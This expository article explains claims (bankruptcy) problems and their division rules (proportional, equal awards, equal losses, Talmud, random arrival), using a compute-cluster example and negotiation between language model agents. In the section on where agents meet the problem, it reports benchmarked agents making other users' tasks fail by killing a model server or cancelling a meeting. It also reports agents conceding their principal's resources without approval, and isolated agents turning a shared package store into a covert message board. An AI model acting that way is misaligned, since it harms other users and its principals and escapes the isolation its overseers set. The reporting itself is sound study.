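# Dividing too little among unequal needs: claims problems and negotiation between language model agents

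## The problem: several claims, different needs, and not enough to go round

A claims problem arises when several parties have claims on a resource and there is too little of it to meet them all. Economists also call it a bankruptcy problem, after the standard case in which a failed firm's debts exceed its assets and someone must decide how much each creditor gets. The same problem arises among heirs when a will promises more than the dead person owned, and it now also arises among computer programs that act for people.

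Suppose two teams in one organisation share a computing cluster with 150 hours available this week. Team 1 claims 60 hours and team 2 claims 180. The claims total 240 hours, so at least 90 hours will go unmet. Each team has handed the matter to a language model agent, a program built around a model like those that run ChatGPT or Claude. The two agents send each other messages until they agree on a split or give up. How many hours should each team get?

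### What counts as a claims problem

The formal study of such cases began with a 1982 paper by Barry O'Neill. Thomson (2014), in *Axiomatic and game-theoretic analysis of bankruptcy and taxation problems*, a survey of the work that followed, gives the model in a few lines. The amount to divide is the estate, E. Each party i has a claim cᵢ, which is zero or more. The claims and the estate together form a claims problem when

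c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ ≥ E.

Party i's award, xᵢ, is the amount it receives. A list of awards is admissible if no one receives less than zero or more than their claim (0 ≤ xᵢ ≤ cᵢ) and the awards add up to the whole estate (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ = E). A division rule is a function that picks one admissible list of awards for each claims problem.

Under these requirements, team 1 can receive anything from 0 to 60 hours, and team 2 receives the rest, which is between 90 and 150. Team 2 therefore gets at least 90 hours under any admissible division, and only the other 60 are in dispute. An equal split of 75 hours each is ruled out, because team 1 would get 15 hours more than it claims while team 2 went short. The well-known rules, such as division in proportion to claims, each divide the disputed 60 hours differently.

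The model also assumes that the resource can be divided into shares of any size. This is approximately true of hours of computing time, but not of a meeting room or a single software licence. Thomson treats indivisible resources as a variant of the basic model.

### Claims, requests, needs and preferences

In the model a claim is just a number, with nothing attached about where it came from or what the party would do with its award. Negotiators care about both, and they easily run four different quantities together. With some detail filled in, the example looks like this:

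| Quantity | What it measures | Team 1 | Team 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | Hours that the organisation recognises as owed to the team | 60 | 180 |
| Request | Hours that the team's agent asks for | 60 | 180 |
| Need | Hours that the team requires to reach a stated level of functioning | 50 | 40 |
| Preference | Hours that the team would like to have | 100 | 300 |

Team 2 paid for three quarters of the cluster, so its claim is three times as large as Team 1's. It needs 40 hours to finish the one experiment its next paper depends on, and it would use any extra hours for repeat runs to make the result more precise. Team 1 has to retrain a fraud-detection model by Friday. The job takes 50 hours, and stopping at 45 would produce nothing. Team 1 therefore has the smaller claim but the greater need. The two needs total only 90 hours, so the cluster can meet both with 60 hours left over, although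 it cannot meet both claims.

A team's need depends on the level of functioning it is meant to reach. If the stated level for team 2 were a result with the full set of repeat runs, its need would rise to 180 hours, so a skilled negotiator will try to change that level. A need can also exceed a claim. If team 1's job had required 70 hours, no admissible award would have covered it, because the requirements cap that team's award at 60.

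"Claim" can mean an amount that others recognise as owed, such as a debt under a contract, or an amount that somebody asks for. The arithmetic is the same for both, but an agent that raises its request from 60 to 80 hours does not become entitled to 80 by doing so. In the example, the agents are owed 60 and 180 hours, and they begin by asking for exactly those amounts.

Operators of real clusters can compare what users ask for with what they use, and the two often differ widely. Sheinberg, Gupta and Li (2026), in *Plenty of Room in the Middle*, followed 7,399 jobs on a university cluster for ten days in the fall of 2024. Only about a fifth of the requested run times came within a factor of two of the actual run time. Many users reserved far more time than their jobs took, while 34% of jobs ran until they hit their limit, some of them on purpose. Memory requests tend to be too high. The *IN2P3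 Computing Center 2024 Workload Dataset* (2026) covers a centre that serves particle physicists and astrophysicists. On its main partition, the scheduler allocated 95% of the memory and the jobs used 50%.

Users may request more than they need out of caution rather than greed. *Enabling users to work sustainably on shared institute computing resources* (2026) explains that a job that declares too little memory may fail, so users routinely add a large safety margin. A request above need is therefore weak evidence of dishonesty. Usage is also an imperfect measure of need, since a job that hits its time limit may have needed more than it got.

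Entitlements track need no better, because the share a group is owed over a month is a poor guide to what it needs on a particular afternoon. *DeepShare* (2026) describes a university cluster of 219 graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing), whose 12 partitions have fixed monthly quotas. Groups submit work in bursts and exhaust their quotas. Further jobs then have to wait because of the quota limit, even though the average GPU ran at under 20% of its computing capacity during the week measured.

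### Agents, principals and failed talks

A language model by itself only produces text in reply to text. It becomes an agent when other software runs it in a loop with tools, as Lee, Hu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Towards Fair Resource Sharing in Agentic LLM Serving* ("LLM" is short for large language model). The model writes a command, the software runs it in a terminal, database or web browser, and the model reads the result and decides on the next step. An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. In the example, the principals are the two teams. In *LLM-X*, Lorenzoni, Alencar and Cowan (2026) built a message exchange for such agents, each of which represents one user and negotiates with the others.

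The hours go to the principal, so the principal loses whatever the agent concedes. In *SCARCE*, an experiment in which coding agents bargain over machine time, Kumar, Abebe and colleagues (2026) saw agents give up a better slot to honour an earlier deal they had made with another agent without any principal's approval.

*Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (Yao, Zou and Hawkins, 2026) describes a simple negotiation by message. Two agents share a pool of resources such as wood and stone. Each has private projects, one of which might require three units of wood and two of stone and earn 50 points. The agents take turns writing up to five messages each, then submit their purchases simultaneously. Their messages are not binding. If their combined purchases exceed the supply of any resource, both get nothing for that round.

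The disagreement outcome is what each party receives when talks fail. In the game of Yao and colleagues, it depends on what the agents try to buy. Agents that have not agreed still submit their purchases, and they get nothing only if those purchases together exceed the supply. When the agents exchanged no messages, their purchases exceeded the supply in about four out of five rounds where their goals conflicted most. In the experiment of Kumar and colleagues, agents that avoid bargaining receive the default allocation of a scheduler, the program that assigns machine time. That default can leave an agent with too little machine time when the scheduler has too little information about the work.

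The disagreement outcome matters because it determines which team can better tolerate delay. Suppose that the cluster stands idle until the two teams' agents agree. Team 1 then misses its Friday deadline and has nothing, while team 2 merely gets its results later. Team 1's agent has reason to accept any offer of 50 hours or more, and team 2's agent can hold out for the other 100. Suppose instead that the organisation imposes 75 hours each if the talks fail, ignoring the cap at claims. Team 2's agent should then be keen to settle, since every admissible division gives its team at least 90, and team 1's agent gains from stalling. The claims and needs are the same in both versions, but in the first the team with the greater need has the weaker bargaining position.

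### Parties and arbiters

Both agents in the example are parties, because each negotiates for a share that goes to its own principal. An arbiter divides the resource among others and takes no share of it.

ACCESS, which allocates time on research computers funded by the US National Science Foundation, acts as an arbiter. For the largest projects, researchers submit a request, and a panel of experts recommends an amount on the merits, deliberately ignoring how much time is available. If the recommendations far exceed the supply, a formula then cuts them all, large ones more than small ones, with priority for projects that the Foundation supports. The request, the recommendation and the award are therefore three separate numbers. A sample award letter from the predecessor programme, XSEDE (2019), mentions requests for more than three times the available time.

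XSEDE reviewers could also recommend exempting a project from the formula if they had already cut it so far that any further cut would prevent it from achieving any of its scientific aims. This is in effect a need floor, a minimum that the arbiter provides before dividing anything else, although XSEDE decided these exemptions case by case.

A language model can fill either role, and the role affects what we can learn from its behaviour. Suppose a model acting as arbiter divides the 150 hours, giving 60 to team 1 and 90 to team 2. It has nothing to gain, so the split is some evidence of what it treats as fair. If the model instead negotiates for team 2 and accepts the same 90 hours after twenty messages, it may have accepted because it treats the split as fair or because it failed to get more.

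### Where agents meet the problem

Agents run into claims problems because they draw on the same finite machines, budgets and supplies as everyone else. *Towards Efficient HPC Systems for Agents* (Zheng, Marthen and colleagues, 2026) describes the best-documented case, Harvard's research cluster for high-performance computing (HPC). In the four weeks from 7 July 2026, people who ran coding agents made up 19.5% of the users observed but accounted for 55.8% of the jobs and 42.7% of the GPU-hours. The agents submitted their jobs to a scheduler, which acted as the arbiter, rather than bargaining with one another. Agents also compete for the computers that run the language models themselves, where one task may take seconds and another hours, as Lee and colleagues point out.

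Without a scheduler or a negotiation, an agent may simply take what it needs. *ClashBench* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a task that required a resource another task was already using. Where the resource has a measurable capacity, the paper's definition of a conflict is close to that of a claims problem, because what the running task occupies and what the new one requires add up to more than the total. Across 17 models, the agent finished its own task and caused the existing one to fail in 44.5% of runs. One agent shut down a program that was serving a model in order to free a GPU. Another cancelled a team's recurring meeting to get the room. In these tests nobody could object on behalf of the existing task, and the agent had the technical power to remove it, so the result leaves open what agents would agree to in a negotiation.

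Kumar and colleagues study a case closer to the running example. Five agents share one machine, and each has its own programming task, deadline and budget of credits. They can run commands on the machine only in time slots that they obtain by bidding and exchanging messages. Some of the agents' arguments depend on the distinctions above. One agent, with five seconds left before its deadline, wrote that going first was "a hard necessity, not a preference". The others could not check this, because agents could not see one another's deadlines. Kumar and colleagues also recount an incident at OpenAI in which about 1,200 agents, meant to work in isolation, used a shared store of software packages as a message board and invented conventions such as HOLD and VETO to manage what they shared.

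Network capacity is another candidate. *LLM-Based Agentic Negotiation for 6G* (Chergui, Rezazadeh and colleagues, 2025) simulates two agents that divide bandwidth and processing power between two services on a mobile network. One service tolerates a delay of 50 milliseconds and the other only 10, so a split that suits the first may make the second useless. The needs are explicit and unequal from the start, and neither service is already entitled to a particular amount.

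### Three questions

There is plenty of research on how people split a resource when dividing it by claims would give a different result from dividing it by needs. There is also some work on language models as arbiters and on agents that bargain, but direct tests of language model agents on claims problems are lacking.

How should agents split a resource by default when there isn't enough to meet every claim? A principal can give instructions, and a contract may settle the split. Often there will be no instructions or contract, and the agents will still follow some norm, whether or not anyone chose it.

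It can be hard to tell from an agreed split which norm an agent follows. Suppose that the two teams' agents settle on 60 hours for team 1 and 90 for team 2. They may have divided the hours equally, but capped team 1's share at its claim of 60. They may instead have met both needs first, 50 hours for team 1 and 40 for team 2, and then shared the remaining 60 equally until team 1 reached its claim. Or team 1's agent may have been more stubborn.

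## The main division rules, worked through with numbers

To tell apart the norms that could explain a split of 60 and 90 hours, we need to know exactly what each one prescribes. An old legal puzzle is a good way to compare them.

The Mishnah, a written code of Jewish law from about 200 CE, is the oldest part of the Talmud. It contains a ruling about a man with three wives, whose marriage contracts promised them 100, 200 and 300 on his death. He left less than the 600 he had promised. The ruling covers three possible estates:

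| Wife's claim | Estate of 100 | Estate of 200 | Estate of 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 33.3 | 50 | 50 |
| 200 | 33.3 | 75 | 100 |
| 300 | 33.3 | 75 | 150 |

The wives share equally in the first column and in proportion to their claims in the last, but the middle column fits neither pattern. Scholars argued over these figures for some 1,500 years, according to *How the Talmud Divides an Estate Among Creditors* (Schecter, 2012). They turned out to follow a distinct division rule, which is easiest to understand after some simpler ones. In the formulas, C is the total of the claims, 600 for the wives and 240 for the teams.

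### Proportional shares, equal awards and equal losses

Under the proportional rule, every party gets the same fraction of its claim:

xᵢ = (cᵢ / C) × E.

Under the proportional rule, the cluster's 150 hours cover 62.5% of the 240 hours the teams claim, so team 1 gets 37.5 hours and team 2 gets 112.5. From an estate of 200, each wife gets a third of her claim: 33.3, 66.7 and 100. The reasoning is that no dollar or hour claimed deserves priority over another. Secular legal systems typically follow this rule, and Zumer, Segal-Halevi and Sarne (2026), in *Bankruptcy Rules for Strategic Agents*, call it the most widely used in practice.

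An equal split treats the parties, rather than the units of their claims, as equally deserving. Each gets E/n, where n is the number of parties, even if that exceeds its claim, as 75 hours would for team 1. The constrained equal awards rule (CEA) removes this defect with a cap:

xᵢ = min(cᵢ, a), where a is the number that makes the awards add up to E.

Under this rule, the parties receive equal shares of the hours until the one with the smallest claim has its full claim. That party drops out, and the others continue in the same way. After the first 120 hours, each team has 60. Team 1 then has its full claim, so the last 30 go to team 2, which ends with 90. From an estate of 200, the wives get 66.7 each, because none of them reaches her full claim. Maimonides, who codified Jewish law in the twelfth century, adopted this rule for estates. As Schecter points out, it gives the wives equal amounts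 at all three estates, so it contradicts the Mishnah's ruling.

The constrained equal losses rule (CEL) equalises what the parties go without:

xᵢ = max(cᵢ − b, 0), where b again makes the awards add up to E.

This rule cuts every claim by the same amount until the total fits. The teams must give up 90 hours, so each loses 45, which leaves 15 for team 1 and 135 for team 2. When the estate is 200, the wives' claims exceed it by 400. An equal cut of 133.3 would push the first wife below zero, so she loses only her full claim of 100. The other two lose 150 each and keep 50 and 150. The first wife receives nothing until the estate exceeds 300.

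Maimonides also applied equal losses, but to auctions rather than estates. If every bidder backs out, the seller loses the highest bid, and Maimonides made the bidders split that loss equally. CEL suits cases where everyone should bear an equal share of a shortage. Compared with CEA, it favours parties with large claims over those with small ones.

### The contested garment

Another passage of the Mishnah concerns two people holding the same garment. One claims all of it and the other claims half. The first gets three quarters and the second a quarter. The medieval commentator Rashi explained that the person who claims half concedes the other half, so only one half is in dispute, and the two share that half equally.

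The contested garment rule extends this reasoning to any two claims. Party 1 concedes max(E − c₁, 0) to party 2, party 2 concedes max(E − c₂, 0) to party 1, and they halve whatever remains. Zumer and colleagues condense this into one formula:

x₁ = [E + min(c₁, E) − min(c₂, E)] / 2.

Team 1 claims 60 of the 150 hours and so concedes 90 to team 2. Team 2 claims more than the cluster has and concedes nothing. The teams split the remaining 60 hours equally, so team 1 gets 30 hours and team 2 gets 120 (90 + 30).

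The rule gives the teams equal awards when there are few hours to divide and equal losses when there are many. With up to 60 hours available, both teams claim the full amount, so each gets half. Between 60 and 180 hours, team 1 stays at 30 and team 2 gets every additional hour. At 180 hours, each team is 30 short of its claim. Beyond that, they split each additional hour equally, so their losses stay equal.

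Rashi's argument is hard to apply to debts. As Schecter notes, the two claims to the garment cannot both be true, whereas a dead man's debts can all be valid. Halving the disputed part makes sense if nobody knows who owns it, but the organisation recognises both teams' claims in full. Team 1 did not ask for the other 90 hours, but it never said that team 2 deserves them. The rule therefore needs a different justification for claims of this kind.

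### The Talmud rule

Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler showed in 1985 how the contested garment rule explains the ruling on the wives. Take the estate of 200, from which the wives get 50, 75 and 75. The first and third wives hold 125 between them. Suppose they pool this money and divide it again by the rule, using their original claims of 100 and 300. The first wife concedes 25, the third concedes nothing, and they halve the other 100. The first wife ends up with 50 and the third with 75, as before. The first and second wives also hold 125 between them, and the rule again gives them 50 and 75. The second and third hold 150, and because each claims all of it, they get 75 each.

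No other division of the 200 passes this test for all three pairs. The textbook chapter *Analysis of a Bankruptcy Problem from the Talmud* gives the example of 40, 60 and 100. The first two wives together receive 100, and each claims at least that much. The contested garment rule would give them 50 each, so the first wife has grounds to object.

Aumann and Maschler proved that every claims problem, with any number of parties, has exactly one list of awards that passes the test for every pair. The Talmud rule picks that list. Their proof was algebraic, but the political scientist Marek Kaminski later found one that uses connected vessels of water. Each party has a vessel with an upper and a lower chamber, joined by a thin neck, and each chamber holds half of the party's claim. All the vessels have the same height and base area, so a smaller claim means a longer neck. The vessels connect at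 the bottom and share an amount of water equal to the estate.

The water settles at the same level in every vessel. With two vessels, the amounts they hold are the contested garment awards. If we disconnect the vessels and then relink any two, no water flows because their levels already match, so a division that passes the test for every pair exists. Conversely, if a division passes the test for every pair, the levels match in every pair and therefore in all the vessels. The total amount of water determines that common level, so there is only one such division.

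The rule also has a formula:

- if E ≤ C/2, then xᵢ = min(cᵢ/2, a);
- if E > C/2, then xᵢ = max(cᵢ/2, cᵢ − b).

As before, a and b are the numbers that make the awards add up to E. In the wives' case, the first 150 is split equally among all three, which gives the first wife 50, half of her claim. She waits while the next 100 is split equally between the other two, which brings the second wife to half of her claim. The next 50 goes to the third wife alone, so at 300 each wife has half of her claim. Above 300, the order reverses. The third wife takes the next 50, which brings her loss down to the second wife's. Those two share the following 100 equally, and all three share the last 150 equally.

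Aumann and Maschler suggested that the change of method at half is linked to a Talmudic principle that "more than half is like the whole". Schecter explains it with the example of a lender. If the borrower's property is worth less than half the loan, the lender cannot have been relying on the property, so any repayment is a gain. If the property is worth more than half the loan, the lender expects to get everything back and experiences any shortfall as a loss.

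### Random arrival

The formal model that Aumann and Maschler worked with came from O'Neill (1980), in *A Problem of Rights Arbitration from the Talmud*, the working paper behind the 1982 article. O'Neill also proposed a rule of a different kind. Imagine that the claimants race to the bank. The first to arrive collects their full claim, or the whole estate if it is smaller than the claim. The next collects what they can from the remainder, and so on until the money is gone. The random arrival rule gives each party its average over all possible orders of arrival. With the wives and an estate of 200, the six orders are:

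| Order of arrival | Wife 1 (claim 100) | Wife 2 (claim 200) | Wife 3 (claim 300) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 0 | 200 | 0 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 0 | 200 | 0 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 0 | 0 | 200 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 0 | 200 |
| Average | 33.3 | 83.3 | 83.3 |

If the parties would otherwise race, and nobody knows who would win, each can expect to get its average amount. The rule gives each party that amount without the race, so being faster brings no advantage.

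The teams can arrive in only two orders. If team 1 comes first, the split is 60 and 90. If team 2 comes first, it is 0 and 150. The average is 30 and 120, the same as under the contested garment rule. The two rules always give the same split for two parties, because party 1 gets min(c₁, E) if it arrives first and max(E − c₂, 0) if it arrives second, and the average of these two amounts is the contested garment formula. The Talmud rule also reduces to that formula for two parties, so no one can tell from a negotiation between two agents which of the three rules they follow.

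The number of orders grows quickly with the number of parties, reaching more than 3.6 million for ten. Yamazaki and Matsui (2025), in *On Computing the Shapley Value in Bankruptcy Games*, prove that computing the random arrival awards is NP-complete, so computer scientists expect no method that is fast in every case. They also give shortcuts for whole-number claims and an approximation by random sampling. The Talmud awards are easy to compute for any number of parties.

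### The awards side by side

| Rule | Wives, estate 100 | Wives, estate 200 | Wives, estate 300 | Teams, 150 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 33.3 / 33.3 / 33.3 | 66.7 / 66.7 / 66.7 | 100 / 100 / 100 | 75 / 75 |
| CEA | 33.3 / 33.3 / 33.3 | 66.7 / 66.7 / 66.7 | 100 / 100 / 100 | 60 / 90 |
| Proportional | 16.7 / 33.3 / 50 | 33.3 / 66.7 / 100 | 50 / 100 / 150 | 37.5 / 112.5 |
| Talmud | 33.3 / 33.3 / 33.3 | 50 / 75 / 75 | 50 / 100 / 150 | 30 / 120 |
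| Random arrival | 33.3 / 33.3 / 33.3 | 33.3 / 83.3 / 83.3 | 50 / 100 / 150 | 30 / 120 |
| CEL | 0 / 0 / 100 | 0 / 50 / 150 | 0 / 100 / 200 | 15 / 135 |

Most of the rules differ from one another only when the estate is 200. When it is 100, four of them divide it equally, and when it is 300, three of them give each claimant half of their claim.

Team 1's job is worthless unless it gets 50 hours. An equal split or CEA gives it enough, but the other rules give it between 15 and 37.5 hours, which would be wasted. None of the formulas contains a term for need. CEA covers team 1's need only because the team's claim happens to be small but larger than its need.

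### The coalition game

Cooperative game theory studies what groups of players can secure for themselves, and two of the rules above have a second derivation there. Any group of parties is a coalition. In the bankruptcy game, a coalition S is worth whatever is left of the estate once everyone outside S has collected their full claim, or zero if nothing is left:

v(S) = max(0, E − the sum of the claims outside S).

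Team 1 alone is worth max(0, 150 − 180) = 0, team 2 alone is worth 150 − 60 = 90, and together they are worth 150. For the wives with an estate of 200, the second and third wives together are worth 200 − 100 = 100, all three are worth 200, and every other coalition is worth 0.

Requiring every coalition to get at least its worth does not rule out any admissible list of awards. Each party alone is worth at least zero, so no award can be negative. The coalition of everyone except party i is worth at least E − cᵢ, so party i cannot get more than its claim. These are the requirements for an admissible list, and every admissible list also gives the larger coalitions at least their worth. Game theorists need a further principle to single out one list, and the two that matter here are the nucleolus and the Shapley value.

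David Schmeidler introduced the nucleolus in 1969. It is based on each coalition's excess, which is the total its members receive minus the coalition's worth. The nucleolus is the list of awards that makes the smallest excess as large as possible, then the next smallest, and so on.

When the wives share an estate of 200, the first wife alone has an excess of x₁. The other two together receive 200 − x₁ and are worth 100, so their excess is 100 − x₁. These excesses add up to 100, so the smaller is at most 50, and it reaches 50 only if x₁ = 50. The second and third wives then have 150 to share. The next smallest excess is the smaller of x₂ and x₃, which is largest when both are 75. The nucleolus is therefore 50, 75 and 75, as in the Mishnah.

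Aumann and Maschler proved that the nucleolus of the bankruptcy game always equals the Talmud awards. They found this before they thought of the garment. Aumann later recalled that they wrote the Mishnah's nine numbers on a blackboard and tried the Shapley value, which did not fit. One of them then suggested the nucleolus, and the other objected that the sages could not have known such a modern idea. They computed it anyway, and all nine numbers matched. They then searched the literature and found a consistency property of the nucleolus, which led them to the pairwise test, a rule ancient jurists could have understood.

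A party's Shapley value is the average increase in worth it brings when the parties join a coalition one at a time, taken over all possible orders of joining. If the wives join in the order second, third, first, a coalition of the second wife alone is worth 0, the second and third together are worth 100, and all three are worth 200. In this order, the second wife is therefore credited with 0, the third with 100 and the first with 100.

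The bank would pay the same amounts if the wives arrived in the opposite order, 1, 3, 2. A coalition's worth is calculated as if everyone outside it had already collected, so joining last has the same effect as arriving first. Each order of joining therefore gives the same amounts as the reverse order of arrival, and the averages over all orders are equal. The Shapley value of the game is 33.3, 83.3 and 83.3, the same as the random arrival awards.

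Not every division rule has a counterpart of this kind. A rule can be computed from the coalition game if and only if it disregards the part of any claim that exceeds the estate. Curiel, Maschler and Tijs found this condition in 1987, and *On Bankruptcy Game Theoretic Interval Rules* (Branzei, Dall'Aglio and Tijs, 2013) restates it. If a party claims the whole estate or more, every coalition without that party is worth zero whatever the exact amount, so the excess doesn't affect the game. Each claim can be recovered from the game up to the size of the estate, because E minus the worth of the coalition of everyone except party i equals the smaller of cᵢ and E.

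### Properties that separate the rules

Since the rules give such different awards, economists compare them by general properties as well as by examples. Five are especially useful.

**Equal treatment of equals** requires that parties with equal claims get equal awards. *Historical claims problems (2025)* calls this the basic requirement of impartiality, and all the rules above meet it. The requirement compares only claims, so two teams with the same claim must get the same number of hours even if one needs far more.

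**Consistency.** A rule is consistent if, when some parties take their awards and leave, the others can redivide what remains by the same rule and nobody's award changes. The pairwise test for the wives is the special case in which all but two leave. The proportional rule, CEA, CEL and the Talmud rule are consistent because each award depends only on the party's own claim and one number common to all, such as a or b, and the same number still makes the remaining awards add up to what is left. Random arrival is not consistent. From an estate of 200, it gives the first two wives 33.3 and 83.3, or 116.7 together. If they redivide the 116.7 by random arrival, they get 50 and 66.7.

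**Self-duality.** A self-dual rule divides a loss the same way it would divide a gain of the same size. The teams have 150 hours and are 90 short. Under the contested garment rule they lose 30 and 60 hours, and they would also receive 30 and 60 if there were only 90 hours to divide. CEA is not self-dual. It gives the teams 60 and 90 of the 150 hours, so team 2 bears the whole 90-hour loss, but it would divide 90 available hours into 45 and 45. CEL divides the 90-hour loss into 45 and 45, and in general CEL divides losses the way CEA divides gains, and vice versa.

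Self-duality explains why the three agreements at an estate of 300 were inevitable. Write R(E) for the list of awards that a rule R picks, with the claims c held fixed. The losses are c − R(E), and the total loss is C − E, so a self-dual rule satisfies

R(E) = c − R(C − E).

If the estate is half the total claims, then C − E equals E, and the equation becomes R(E) = c − R(E), so R(E) = c/2. Every self-dual rule therefore gives each claimant half of their claim, which Thomson calls the midpoint property. For the teams, the midpoint is 120 hours, which the proportional, Talmud and random arrival rules all divide into 30 and 90.

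For random arrival, Yamazaki and Matsui prove the midpoint result directly by pairing each order of arrival with its reverse. With an estate of 300, wives 1, 2 and 3 receive 100, 0 and 200 if they arrive in the order 1, 3, 2, and 0, 200 and 100 if they arrive in the order 2, 3, 1. Each wife's two amounts add up to her full claim. The same is true of every other pair of orders, so each wife receives half her claim on average.

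**Securement** requires that each party get at least 1/n of its claim, or 1/n of the estate if its claim exceeds the estate. Team 1 must therefore get at least 30 hours and team 2 at least 75. CEL violates securement because it gives team 1 only 15. The proportional rule satisfies it for the teams but not for the wives when the estate is 100. The first wife should then get at least 33.3 but receives 16.7. Random arrival always satisfies securement, because each party comes first in 1/n of the orders and then collects its whole claim, or the whole estate if its claim is larger.

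**Irrelevance of claims above the estate.** A rule has this property if cutting a claim that exceeds the estate down to the size of the estate changes no award. Team 2 claims 180 hours when only 150 are available. If it claimed 1,000 instead, the contested garment rule would still give it 120 hours and CEA would still give it 90. But its award would rise from 112.5 to 141.5 hours under the proportional rule, and CEL would give it all 150. This difference matters a good deal if a party can inflate its claim.

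| Property | Proportional | CEA | CEL | Talmud | Random arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal treatment of equals | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Consistency | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Self-duality | yes | no | no | yes | yes |
| Securement | no | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Irrelevance of claims above the estate | no | yes | no | yes | yes |

The Talmud rule has all five properties. Juan Moreno-Ternero and Antonio Villar proved in 2004 that it is the only rule that combines consistency, self-duality and securement. The table shows that all three are needed, because the proportional rule has the other two without securement, CEA has them without self-duality, and random arrival has them without consistency. The proof gives the contested garment rule the support it lacked when both claims are valid, since anyone who accepts the three properties has to accept the Talmud rule, whatever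 they think of Rashi's argument about concessions.

The number of "yes" entries a rule gets in the table still doesn't measure its fairness, because it depends on which properties someone chose to list. O'Neill showed that, under a few mild conditions, only the proportional rule ensures that parties never gain by splitting or merging their claims. If the table included that property, the Talmud rule would no longer satisfy every property listed. Self-duality is also open to dispute. If losing hours hurts a small team more than a large one, there is no obvious reason to divide losses and gains in the same way.

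### The family from equal losses to equal awards

The Talmud rule changes its method when every party has half of its claim, but one could put the change anywhere else. Villar and Moreno-Ternero (2001), in *The TAL-Family of Rules for Bankruptcy Problems*, replaced the half with a parameter θ between 0 and 1. Zumer and colleagues give the formula for the resulting rule, TAL-θ:

- if E ≤ θC, then xᵢ = min(θcᵢ, a);
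- if E > θC, then xᵢ = max(θcᵢ, cᵢ − b).

With θ = 1 the first line always applies, and the rule is CEA. With θ = 0 the second line applies, and the rule is CEL. With θ = 1/2 it is the Talmud rule, the only self-dual member of the family. Increasing θ shifts the division in favour of smaller claims.

With 150 hours to divide, team 1 gets 15 hours for any θ up to 1/4. Above that, it gets 60θ hours, which is 30 at θ = 1/2 and 60 at θ = 1. Team 1 gets the 50 hours it needs only if θ is at least 5/6. Any split that gives team 1 more than 15 and at most 60 hours therefore corresponds to one value of θ, so θ can be used to measure how far a settlement favours the smaller claim.

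The scale cannot distinguish the proportional rule from TAL-θ when θ equals E/C. The proportional rule does not belong to the TAL family, but at that value both rules give every party the fraction θ of its claim. For the teams, θ is then 5/8 and the awards are 37.5 and 112.5 hours. The two rules differ when the supply changes. If the cluster had only 100 hours, the proportional rule would give the teams 25 and 75, while TAL-5/8 would still give 37.5 to team 1 and the remaining 62.5 to team 2.

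## Where need fits into the theory, and where it does not

The standard division rules use only the estate and each party's claim, so the parties' needs do not affect the awards.

Suppose again that the cluster has 150 hours and the teams claim 60 and 180, but their needs are different. In the first version, team 1 needs 55 hours and team 2 needs 60. In the second, team 1 needs 10 and team 2 needs 120. The needs total 115 hours in the first version and 130 in the second, so the cluster could meet both teams' needs in either version.

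| Rule | Awards (team 1 / team 2) | Needs of 55 and 60 | Needs of 10 and 120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEA | 60 / 90 | both met | team 2 is 30 short |
| Proportional | 37.5 / 112.5 | team 1 is 17.5 short | team 2 is 7.5 short |
| Contested garment | 30 / 120 | team 1 is 25 short | both met |
| CEL | 15 / 135 | team 1 is 40 short | both met |

The proportional rule leaves a team short in both versions, and each of the other rules meets both teams' needs in only one. No rule that depends only on the estate and the claims could do better, because it must give the same split in both versions. If team 1 gets the 55 hours it needs in one version, team 2 gets at most 95, which is less than the 120 it needs in the other. The standard rules all depend only on the estate and the claims, so none of them responds to differences in need.

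### Four ways to bring need in

The simplest remedy is to treat each team's need as its claim, ignoring what the organisation owes it, and apply a standard rule to the hours needed. This assumes that an hour of need counts the same whoever has it, and that the teams' needs refer to comparable levels of functioning. If team 1's need is the minimum for one job while team 2's includes a comfortable number of repeat runs, the two numbers don't measure the same thing. The method also fails when the estate covers both needs. If the teams need 55 and 60 hours, there is no claims problem to solve, and the method doesn't determine how to divide the remaining 35 hours. It also gives team 2 no credit for having paid for three quarters of the cluster.

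Need can instead be a floor. Each team first gets its minimum, and the rest is divided according to the claims. Nobody has to judge whether a shortage of 20 hours is twice as bad as one of 10, or whose shortage matters more. But every hour below a floor takes priority over every hour above one, so the division depends heavily on where the floors are set.

A third possibility is that need makes a claim stronger without making it larger. Wintein and Heilmann (2024), in *How to be absolutely fair Part I*, distinguish the amount of a claim from its strength, which measures how much reason there is to satisfy it compared with the claims of others. Their weighted proportional rule multiplies each claim cᵢ by its strength sᵢ before dividing:

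xᵢ = sᵢcᵢ / (s₁c₁ + … + sₙcₙ) × E.

If team 1's need makes its claim twice as strong as team 2's, its 60 hours count as 120, and the teams get 60 and 90. This is also the CEA split, so weighting by need is another possible explanation for an agreement on 60 and 90. If the claim is only one and a half times as strong, they get 50 and 100. Someone therefore has to choose the ratio, and a team's need for 55 hours doesn't determine what it should be. Team 1 would need a ratio of about 1.74 to get its 55. Weighting also treats every hour of a claim as equally needed, even if the last few hours would be of no use.

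Finally, need can determine how much each further hour helps. In the original example, team 1's job takes exactly 50 hours, while team 2 still gains from hours beyond its 40. If the aim is the greatest total benefit, team 1 should get 50 hours and team 2 the other 100, as long as the fraud-detection model is worth more than 50 hours of repeat runs. That comparison may be easy, but with only 80 hours the cluster could not complete both jobs, and someone would have to decide whether the fraud-detection model is worth more than team 2's paper. This approach requires the most information, because we must measure the benefits to different parties on a common scale. It also makes claims irrelevant unless we add them back as limits.

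### Serving the floors first

Floors are the easiest of the four to combine with existing entitlements. Let fᵢ be party i's floor and F the total of the floors. If no floor exceeds its party's claim and F is at most E, we can serve the floors and divide the remainder in proportion to the unmet claims:

xᵢ = fᵢ + (cᵢ − fᵢ) / (C − F) × (E − F).

With floors of 55 and 60, 35 hours remain. The unmet claims are 5 and 120, so the teams get another 1.4 and 33.6 hours and end with 56.4 and 93.6. With floors of 10 and 120, 20 hours remain for unmet claims of 50 and 60, and the final awards are 19.1 and 130.9. Each team now has what it needs in both versions.

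Team 1's floor of 55 hours reduces team 2's award from 112.5 hours under the proportional rule to 93.6. Floors also do not settle the whole division, since any standard rule could divide the remainder. Dividing it by equal awards would give 60 and 90 hours in one version and 20 and 130 in the other.

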